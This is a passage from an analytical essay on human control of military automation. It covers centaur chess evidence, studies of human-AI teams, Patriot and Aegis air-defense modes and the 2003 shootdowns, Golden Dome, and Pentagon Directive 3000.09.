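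*Ghost in the Machine*, an article published in March 2025, rejects the prediction itself. It starts from the causes of war that Thucydides identified and argues that when a war is existential and the two sides have similar technology, they keep escalating until only large numbers of people can settle it. New weapons have often persuaded peacetime planners that they could control war's violence, and the article counts uncrewed systems as the latest case. Work was planning for a war between sides with similar technology, so the objection is serious for a strategy that expected to need fewer people at the front. It has less bearing on whether people or weapons should choose the targets, since a country could mobilize a very large army and still leave that choice to its weapons.

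## Centaur chess and the evidence on human-machine teams

Robert Work's strategy depended on the claim that a person working with a machine will beat a machine working alone, and his favorite evidence was a 2005 chess tournament. The claim was true of chess at the time, but it became less true as chess programs improved. In experiments on other kinds of work, human-machine teams have on average done worse than the better of the two partners working alone. Most of the good reasons that remain for keeping a person in charge of a weapon are not about accuracy.

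### The 2005 tournament

The former world champion Garry Kasparov came up with centaur chess after IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. In June 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each with a PC beside him. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that a month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The match with computers ended 3–3, because the machines had removed his advantage in calculation. The result was an early hint that a computer partner can make a strong player's skill matter less.

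In 2005 the chess server Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any help, including computers and grandmasters. An anonymous entry called ZackS won. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified it as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and about 1400. Some grandmasters in the field had ratings 1,000 points higher. In the final the pair beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5, although he also had computers and the help of a colleague rated above 2600.

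The winners described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs and relied mainly on two commercial programs, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they usually picked up to three candidates, divided them up for analysis and compared the programs' evaluations. Sometimes they overruled the programs. At move 23 of the decisive game, nearly every program favored a pawn move, but they moved their queen because they thought it would force Dobrov to misplace his.

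Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. The decisive game lasted 58 moves, so the winners had an average of about 77 seconds per move. They still listed the "rather short time control" among their problems, because they could not always work out complicated positions in time. A ship's crew facing a fast missile may have half a minute for the entire engagement.

Work's account at the 2015 Reagan forum, as recorded in the Department of Defense transcript, is mostly right, although he said the amateurs won $20,000. The first prize was $10,000, and his figure is closer to the whole prize fund. More importantly, he left out that the grandmasters had computers too. The final was between two human-machine teams, so it could not show that such teams beat machines alone. The winners were amateur chess players, but they were experienced at playing with computers. Stephen told ChessBase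 during the event that he had played more than 10,000 games on the server using chess programs. Kasparov drew a more careful lesson from the result: a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine by using a better process.

The rest of the field provides better evidence for Work's claim. Hydra, a chess supercomputer from Abu Dhabi, entered in two versions, and ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called their elimination the shock of the event. The 16-processor version played without human help and came 24th out of 43. The 32-processor version had some human help and came 16th, though its team blamed new software it had not fully tested. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Only one was a machine playing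 alone, and it lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer. One tournament is a small sample, but teams seem to have been stronger than machines in 2005.

### How the human advantage shrank

Machines playing alone soon became competitive. In June 2007 a 32-processor computer called Mission Control finished first among 112 entrants in the stage before the finals of another freestyle tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then came sixth in the finals, which a husband-and-wife team won (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compared the moves of freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with those of computers playing alone, using a later program, Stockfish 4, as the judge. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same move as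 Stockfish, but slightly less than half of the top places for keeping their errors small.

By 2014 centaurs had only a narrow advantage over programs playing alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported results after 18 of 29 rounds of a tournament he directed. Centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against such programs, scoring about 56 percent of the points. Twenty of their 24 wins came with the white pieces, and they scored below half with black. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from the opening, which people can prepare in advance, and almost vanished when they gained nothing from that preparation. One privately developed program, running on unusually powerful computers, had an even score against them.

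Nickel also described how people weaken the team by using up time, making mistakes entering moves and misreading the analysis. In one game Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check, but several programs evaluated the resulting position as a draw. He trusted them and headed for an even endgame. While he was thinking, his opponent had seen on another program how strong the check was. Günes showed automation bias even though he was a skilled player with several minutes to decide and more than one program to consult.

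In 2017 centaurs had almost no advantage left over programs playing alone. Partway through that year's $20,000 tournament, a participant posted a table of results (Ozymandias and Steamhammer, *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*). Two entries listed as programs playing alone had 11.5 points from 20 games, and the best centaurs had 11. Most games were draws. The table is unofficial, since its compiler corrected some results that came from slips and lost connections, but participants reached a similar view afterwards. Ozymandias called the gap between the best centaurs and the best programs "negligible" and said that playing as a centaur had become a question of style (Thomas A. Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias, *$20,000 ICUC*). Another participant, Thomas Zipproth, warned that with so many draws, errors such as mouse slips could now dominate the results. Ozymandias (2019) listed no later sponsored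 tournament worth mentioning.

Centaur chess also rewarded a somewhat different skill from the one Work had in mind. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed 112 players through 3,281 conventional, centaur and computer tournaments. In conventional chess, a player rated about 183 points higher was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur chess, a player's own rating no longer predicted wins. Skill at working with chess programs did matter, but it was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. Work's remedy for automation bias was to choose commanders who would draw on their own experience. If war resembles chess in this respect, their experience of war may help less than their experience with the machine.

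The human advantage also shrank in correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move and use any program they like, so lack of time does not explain the decline. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, writes that he used to win by finding moves that computers had missed. He won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He thinks new programs based on neural networks have since left people little to contribute beyond long maneuvering in blocked positions. The 34th championship final began in December 2024. In the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for August 2026, Tani wrote that 54 percent of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

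Chess is probably a draw with best play, so once programs rarely make mistakes, even a better player has almost nothing left to exploit. Draws between centaurs therefore do not prove that the people were useless. War has no such limit, and it involves hidden information and changing rules. The two sides also cannot repeat it thousands of times to learn which is better. These differences are good reasons not to infer from chess that people will become unnecessary in war, or from the 2005 tournament that human-machine teams will win.

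Defense writers often made that inference anyway. In his 2015 note to the press, Scharre called human-machine teams the strongest players in chess and predicted that they would be the strongest in combat too. His chess claim was still defensible then, though only narrowly. It was out of date by 2024, when *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* still presented centaur chess teams as better players than either a human or a machine alone.

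### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from more than 100 experiments that tested human-AI teams on many tasks besides chess. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by a small but real 0.23 standard deviations. Teams did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

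Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so the result might not have applied to newer models. The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments and add them to the analysis. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its October 2026 results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) draw on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong, but the main finding is the same as in 2024.

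Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include the AI working alone. The rest compare people who have AI with people who do not, and the people with AI usually do better. A military test that compares officers with and without an AI tool can show that the tool helps them, but it can't show that the officers improve on the tool, which was the subject of Work's claim.

Results also varied widely around the average. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits Work's idea of giving each side what it does best. Paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so trained officers might do better than the average suggests. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an organization has to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. Chess ratings provide that information, but many military tasks have no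 comparable records, and an enemy may be trying to make past records misleading.

### When human review helps

Suppose a program marks 100 vehicles as enemy tanks and is right about 90 of them. An officer reviews the list and rejects 10, of which four are civilian trucks and six are tanks. The officer has corrected four errors but introduced six new ones, so the team is right about 88 vehicles, two fewer than the program alone.

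Review improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Let *a* be the share of cases the program gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Then review helps when

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*, or equivalently *c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The officer corrected 4 of 10 errors and spoiled 6 of 90 correct answers, so *c*/*s* is 6. To improve on a program that is right 90 percent of the time, the officer would need a ratio above 9. If the program were right only 70 percent of the time, the same officer would correct 12 errors and spoil fewer than five correct answers, and the team would be right about 77 of the 100 vehicles. If the program were right 99 percent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99. A reviewer can therefore go from helping to harming because the program improves,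 without getting worse at the job. That is close to what happened in chess, and it is one explanation for the pattern in the 2024 study.

A reviewer does best with information that the program lacks. An officer who has heard from a patrol that refugees are using a certain road can catch errors that don't show in the drone video, while one who looks at the same video for ten seconds is less likely to tell the program's mistakes from its successes.

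Reviewers can fail by trusting the program too much or too little. If the officer approves everything, the team identifies 90 vehicles correctly, the same number as the program alone. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both failures in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias (trusting the system too much), which leveled off among those who knew the most.

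The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the sizes of the effects probably do not carry over to a command post. But the pattern suggests that a short introduction to an AI tool could turn an officer who distrusts it into one who trusts it too much, and military forces tend to give short introductions when they are in a hurry. Trained operators can also trust a system too much, as the experience of Patriot missile crews shows.

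### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Accuracy counts every error equally. In the tank example, the officer's review lowered accuracy from 90 to 88 and let six tanks escape, but it cut attacks on civilian trucks from ten to six. Many commanders would accept that trade, and the laws of war favor it because they require attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is military. A person who can only veto attacks may therefore be worth having even if the team becomes less accurate overall. How much accuracy to give up depends on what the escaping tanks would do next.

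Some legal judgments have no agreed correct answer against which to measure accuracy. For example, a commander must decide whether an attack's expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with its military advantage. Reasonable commanders can disagree about this, and an experiment can show whether a program agrees with them but not whether it is right. A military can also hold a commander, but not a program, responsible for an unlawful attack. This is a good reason to have a person in charge, but a commander who lacks the time and information to decide otherwise is there mainly to take the blame.

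A person may also see through a trick that fools a machine. In 1985, when Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once, he got into trouble in one game and escaped by offering a sacrifice that the computer should have refused. An enemy will look for similar tricks against targeting software. A person offers some protection against them if he or she does not rely on the same software for information. But enemies also deceive people, and computers can learn to handle hidden information. Kasparov suggested in 2010 that bluffing might make poker harder for computers than chess, though he noted that they were improving at poker too. Computers have since beaten top professionals at poker.

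Scharre used reasons like these to make a more general argument in a law journal article, *Centaur Warfighting* (2016), whose subtitle calls humans versus automation a "false choice". He separated a human operator's three jobs. As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon needs in order to work. As a moral agent, the person judges whether using force is right. As a fail-safe, the person steps in when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change. Engineers can automate the first job without automating the other two, so a military can have a machine's speed and precision and still keep human judgment.

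Scharre's argument is a better defense of the centaur than the chess analogy, because chess tests only the operator's job. The finding that dividing up a task helps also gives the argument some support. But the three jobs are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Operators learn to recognize a malfunction partly by doing the routine work, so someone who only watches may be a poor fail-safe. A moral agent also cannot judge an attack without knowing what the target is, and that knowledge may come entirely from the machine. The argument shows that militaries do not have to choose between people and automation in general, but they may still have to choose in a particular engagement that lasts half a minute.

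### Minotaurs

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue that future human-machine teams may resemble minotaurs, which have a bull's head on a human body, rather than centaurs, which have a human head on a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect AI to become better than people at planning and coordinating a battle before robots can match soldiers at physical tasks such as moving through a ruined building. If so, it would make military sense for machines to give the orders and people to carry them out.

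The later history of centaur chess makes this more plausible. In the 2014 tournament, the technical difference between a centaur and a program playing alone was that a person entered the centaur's moves by hand. That person might have spent weeks preparing openings or might have been copying the program's choices. By 2017, participants' main worry about people was that they would make careless mistakes. Players had less and less reason to depart from the program's advice, although no rule had taken decisions away from them.

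Something similar could happen in a headquarters. A commander who keeps formal authority but always accepts the machine's plan is already directing soldiers on its behalf. If the plans are good, overruling them could get people killed, and the commander might have to explain the decision. Sparrow and Henschke's argument is therefore partly moral, because if machine command won battles with fewer casualties, refusing it would also need a justification.

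However, the prediction depends on the relative pace of two technologies, which varies between kinds of warfare. Small drones already do much of the physical work of attacking, so a military could automate that work as well as the decision-making in the air. Infantry fighting fits the minotaur model better, because machines still struggle with stairs, rubble and frightened civilians.

A machine may also plan well without commanders having good reason to obey it. Chess players learned to trust programs over many thousands of games with clear results. War provides few comparable cases, the enemy adapts between them, and nobody learns what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected. Militaries could put machines in charge without good evidence that they command better than people do. A commander who wanted to resist would struggle, for the same reason, to show that human judgment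 is better.

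## Air and missile defense: weapons that already fire at machine speed

The US military had weapons that could fire without a person's approval decades before Robert Work made his exception for attacks at machine speed. These weapons defend ships, bases and troops against missiles, which can arrive too fast for a person to respond usefully. Their record mostly supports the exception, but it also shows that a crew's power to stop the machine can be of very little use.

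### How much time a crew has

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile flying just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. With heights in meters, the distance in kilometers at which a ship's radar can first see it is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

A radar 20 meters above the water can see a missile flying at 5 meters from about 28 kilometers away. Suppose that the radar and its software need 4 seconds to confirm the detection, that the ship's interceptors average 1 kilometer a second, and that the captain wants to hit the missile at least 5 kilometers away so that debris does not reach the ship. Under these illustrative assumptions, little time remains to decide whether to fire.

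| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at Mach 6 (about 2 km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 93 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Latest useful launch, counted from first detection | 72 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Time left to decide, after 4 seconds of identification | 68 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Against the slower missile, an officer can take 20 seconds to approve a shot, and the interceptor will still meet the missile 16 kilometers out. If the interceptor misses, the crew can spend 5 seconds confirming the miss and another 20 approving a second shot, which will meet the missile more than 6 kilometers out. Against the faster missile, the officer has time to press a button but not to check anything. The crew also has no time for a second attempt, so if they want two chances they have to fire two interceptors at once.

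Large numbers of missiles cause the same problem as high speed. If 20 of the slower missiles come over the horizon together, an officer who handles them one at a time has about three seconds for each. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defense system for more than 35 years, is skeptical of automated weapons, but he thinks a mass attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires them. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) warns that operators who trust the machine too little in such an attack could interfere with it and lose the battle.

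The 14 seconds are a worst case. A missile at Mach 6 would probably not fly 5 meters above the water, because the dense air there would slow and heat it severely. At an altitude of 20 kilometers, it would come over the ship's horizon about 600 kilometers away, giving the ship five minutes if its radar could detect the missile at that range. An aircraft carrying a radar at 9,000 meters could detect even the sea-skimming missile from about 400 kilometers away. Earlier detection can therefore sometimes give a military more time for a human decision, provided that the ship receives the aircraft's data and can rely on it.

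### Approving a shot and vetoing one

Patriot, which the Army first fielded in 1984, has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode. In both, the radar detects an object and the software classifies it by type. According to MIT Technology Review, the system also sends aircraft a coded signal asking them to identify themselves as friends, and displays its conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen. The crew adds whatever it knows from other sources and applies the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, an operator "in the loop" must authorize the launch, while in automatic mode an operator "on the loop" can only veto it. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight.

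Hawley mainly objects that Patriot's automatic mode is all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what it does. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles, which fought almost entirely by computer once someone authorized it to start. That was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where few other objects were flying and a wasted shot would have mattered little. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, so the Army told crews in its early guidance not to use the automatic mode.

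The 1991 Gulf War changed this, because crews had to defend against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles and the semi-automatic mode was too slow. Hawley heard several stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nothing went badly wrong, and the Army came home confident in the automatic mode. He tried to persuade its trainers and developers to be more careful, but failed.

Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, gives its crews more choices. Paul Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training center in Virginia for his 2018 book *Army of None* and described four modes. In manual mode, the crew does most of the work. In semi-automatic mode, the computer works out how to hit a target and a person decides whether to do so. Auto SM automates more of the sequence but still waits for a person to act before it launches a missile. Only Auto-Special fires at anything that meets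 its rules unless someone intervenes.

Officers write those rules, called doctrine statements, in advance, and the captain approves them. A rule can specify a target's speed, height and direction, so officers can let the computer shoot at fast sea-skimming missiles but require human approval for everything else. The crew can also turn a key that prevents the ship from launching at all.

Work illustrated his exception with Israel's Iron Dome, which he said "essentially takes over", but the decision he described was which rockets to ignore. If the computer is wrong, it may waste an interceptor or leave a building undefended. Lives still depend on this choice, because someone has to tell the computer which places are worth defending. But a mistake about which rockets to ignore would not shoot down an airliner, so the example makes automatic defense look safer than it is in crowded airspace.

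### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On 23 March the software classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot units had no orders to shoot down aircraft in that war, but the rules permitted them to fire on such missiles in self-defense. The interceptor killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

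Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White.

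The commanders had tried to restore human approval with a control meant for something else. In semi-automatic mode, "ready" would have meant "prepare to fire", but in automatic mode it meant "fire". The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. He was in the loop in the sense that nothing would have launched without his order, but he did not realize that he was deciding to fire.

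In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter's crew bombed the Patriot's radar in response, thinking it was an enemy missile site, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and they certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth. But the other two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18 percent rate unacceptable.

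The rate is less surprising given how many friendly aircraft there were. They flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. A system can classify almost everything correctly and still be dangerous if almost everything it detects is friendly. The two shootdowns amounted to about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, yet nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft.

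The board could not fully explain either shootdown, but it found several weaknesses. The coded signals for identifying friendly aircraft had worked very badly, as they had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. Batteries also received little information from other radars, so one could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Better connections might have given crews the time and evidence to question their own radar's readings. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack but not this war.

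An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not stopped the interceptor after it launched. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The board also criticized the training for emphasizing "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley had written a paper on the dangers of automated air defense in 1992, and one of the Army's investigators told him he had predicted everything that happened.

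Hawley's explanation is that people are bad at supervising automatic systems. They have to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens, then understand a confusing situation within seconds. The general who requested his study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. After 1991 the Army made supervision harder by cutting crews' training and using less experienced soldiers. It required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and Hawley thought that in practice a "warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy the rule. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

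After the second shootdown, the Air Force responded by withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. The units now needed specific permission for each shot, which can take longer to get than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the restriction was never tested against an attack. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

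Later changes were more balanced. The Army added checks to the chain of command, put cases like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews how to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reported that crews testing new Patriot software still made similar mistakes, especially when the test departed from its script.

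### What Aegis crews do differently

Aegis crews are better equipped to avoid an accident like the one on 2 April. A captain who wants a second look can choose a mode that waits for approval, or limit automatic fire to one kind of threat, without improvising. Scharre thought that attitudes differed too. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to rely on the machine's judgment, whereas Aegis crews used automation to carry out decisions they had already made and written down about what the computer should shoot at.

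This seems to be a much better way to use automation, but it is hard to know how much safer it has made the ships. Little is public about how often crews have used Auto-Special in combat, and Aegis ships have had serious accidents with people making the decisions. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had approved the shot. The ship's own data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported it descending toward them. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

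*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to both the *Vincennes* disaster and the Patriot shootdowns. It also examines the destroyer *John S. McCain*'s 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The crew was confused before the collision, and investigators found problems with the navigation software. The Navy's review criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on experienced operators, which is close to what Hawley said about the Army. Putting a person in charge of each shot therefore does not prevent this kind of accident if that person relies on a screen that is easy to misread.

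### Why the exception is narrow

The weapons that militaries allow to fire automatically are defensive and supervised, and they mostly cover an area that the crew knows and shoot at targets that are easy to recognize. In 2003 Patriot lacked only the last of these features, but that was enough to get people killed. Its logic was designed for the edge of space, and it was operating in crowded air, where its targets were harder to recognize.

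An offensive weapon would usually have fewer of these features. Defenders can set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended after 2003, but attackers cannot clear civilians off an enemy's roads. A ballistic missile has a distinctive speed and path and carries no people, whereas a truck may be carrying soldiers, refugees or food. A ship's crew can check its own radar and switch the weapon off, but if the link to a weapon 200 kilometers away is jammed, nobody may be able to see what it is about to hit or stop it.

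Some features of air and missile defense also apply to some attacks. A missile searching for warships in an empty stretch of ocean has recognizable targets and a bounded area. That may be a good reason to let the missile choose among the ships, but the reason is not reaction time, and Patriot's success against ballistic missiles is not evidence for allowing it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction by exempting supervised defensive systems from an extra review.

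### Small drones

Cheap drones have greatly increased the number of places that need air defense, but reaction time is often not the main difficulty. A drone detected 5 kilometers away and flying at 50 meters a second takes 100 seconds to arrive, slightly longer than the cruise missile in the example takes. In a swarm, however, there may be too many drones to handle one at a time.

*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes two failures to decide what a drone was or who could act. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Personnel there detected them but could not tell what they were for, and nobody at the base had the authority to stop them. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, as an American drone was returning. No one fired an interceptor, and the explosion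 killed three soldiers. This was the opposite of the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew. An automatic weapon with the same poor information might have stopped the attack or shot down the American drone.

The Pentagon's recent counter-drone policy is also about speed, in this case how fast officials process paperwork. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. It aimed to speed up safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies, and to cut the approval time for tested software from months to days or weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force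 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Neither account describes new permission for weapons to fire automatically. The memo could still affect how well people control these weapons. An official who refuses a request now has to report the risk of refusing, which makes it easier to approve a weapon than to ask for more tests. Patriot's history suggests that a military gains or loses most of its control over an automatic weapon during testing and training, well before anyone has to make a decision in a few seconds.

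### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, a planned defense of the United States against missile attack, would extend automatic defense much further. In written testimony to the Senate, its director, General Michael Guetlein, put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (Guetlein, 2026) describes faster and more numerous Russian and Chinese missiles at length but does not discuss who would approve a launch against them.

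At a conference in August 2025, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed moving the human from in the loop to on the loop for fire control and reducing the people needed from a dozen to "two men in a can". *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (Defense One, 2025) reported his remarks, along with Pentagon slides that mentioned an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" without explaining how it would work. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, went further, saying that Golden Dome must make decisions without human input because there will be so little time (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

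Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) reported that the Army would first define what human operators do at each terminal in its fire control centers and launching stations. This is sensible, since much of the trouble with Patriot came from the jobs that automation left for people. By August 2026, Golden Dome had held its first large tests, which examined the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

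In a fuller answer on 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the program, agree that no chain of command could handle thousands of tracks during a hypersonic attack. But they ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, which targets the system would then engage by itself, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change. The most important human decision might be when to change the mode, as it was for the Patriot crews, but with far more at stake.

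The interceptors planned for orbit are the hardest case. They would have to hit a missile within a few minutes of launch, while its engines were still burning. Although they would be defensive and people could monitor them, they would be shooting at rockets over another country's territory, outside US control, and a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like one carrying a warhead.

Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest learning from Israel's civil defense command, which lets a radar detection trigger a public warning within seconds and without human approval. It can do this because people wrote the rules in advance and tested them against thousands of real launches. Writing the rules early is good advice for Golden Dome too, but nobody will be able to test them against thousands of real nuclear attacks. A mistake could also do more harm, because a false interception could destroy a Russian or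 Chinese rocket during a crisis, whereas a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

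## Directive 3000.09: the written rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its written policy on autonomous weapons, on 21 November 2012, before Robert Work began giving speeches about such weapons and two years before Hagel announced the search for a third offset. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it. A revised version replaced the original on 25 January 2023. The directive is more permissive than Work's speeches in letting the military build weapons that choose their own targets in an attack, as long as senior officials approve. However, it also classifies as autonomous some weapons that Work described as being under human control, which makes it stricter on those weapons.

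A directive is an order from the department's leaders to everyone below them. It is not a law, so later leaders can rewrite it without approval from Congress.

### How the directive sorts weapons

The 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets after activation without "further intervention by a human operator", the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Department of Defense's revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the word "human", but the meaning is the same because the text defines an operator as a person. The definition also covers supervised weapons, so an Aegis cruiser in its automatic mode is using an autonomous weapon even while an officer watches and can stop it. By this definition, the United States has had autonomous weapons since at least the 1980s.

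A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may do nearly everything else, including finding and identifying possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering to the target. A specific target group is a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, not a type of target such as one model of tank.

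Under the directive's rule about types, a machine with the orders in Work's Saipan example, a ranked list of ship types to attack, would count as an autonomous weapon, although Work considered it to be under human control. The directive does not forbid such a weapon, but it requires senior officials to approve it first if it will be used to attack.

The directive does not cover certain systems, such as cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones, so Work's exception for cyber defense never needed an exemption. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which arguably include programs that recommend targets to a person. That gap mattered little in 2012 but became one of the main points of dispute in 2026.

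### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define the phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

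There is a good case for flexibility. A ship's crew with 14 seconds to stop a missile cannot exercise the same kind of judgment as a planner with a day to choose which bridge to strike, and a rule that suited one would not suit the other. But almost any arrangement could pass. A commander exercises some judgment by switching on a defensive gun, and also by sending a drone to hunt over a city for six hours, and the phrase gives no way to tell whether the second is enough. The standard also concerns what a weapon's design allows, so a weapon may fully meet it even when the operator approves every suggestion without looking.

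The directive's more specific requirements probably do more to keep people in control. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions; otherwise, it must stop or request more operator input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and check it again after software changes. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. In April 2003, a pilot died after an officer who lacked this information, or had forgotten it, ordered Patriot launchers to "ready".

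These requirements apply even to weapons that need no special approval. The directive refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and officials decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval twice, in addition to the usual legal and acquisition reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group created by the 2023 revision advises these officials and tells program managers whether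 a weapon needs the review.

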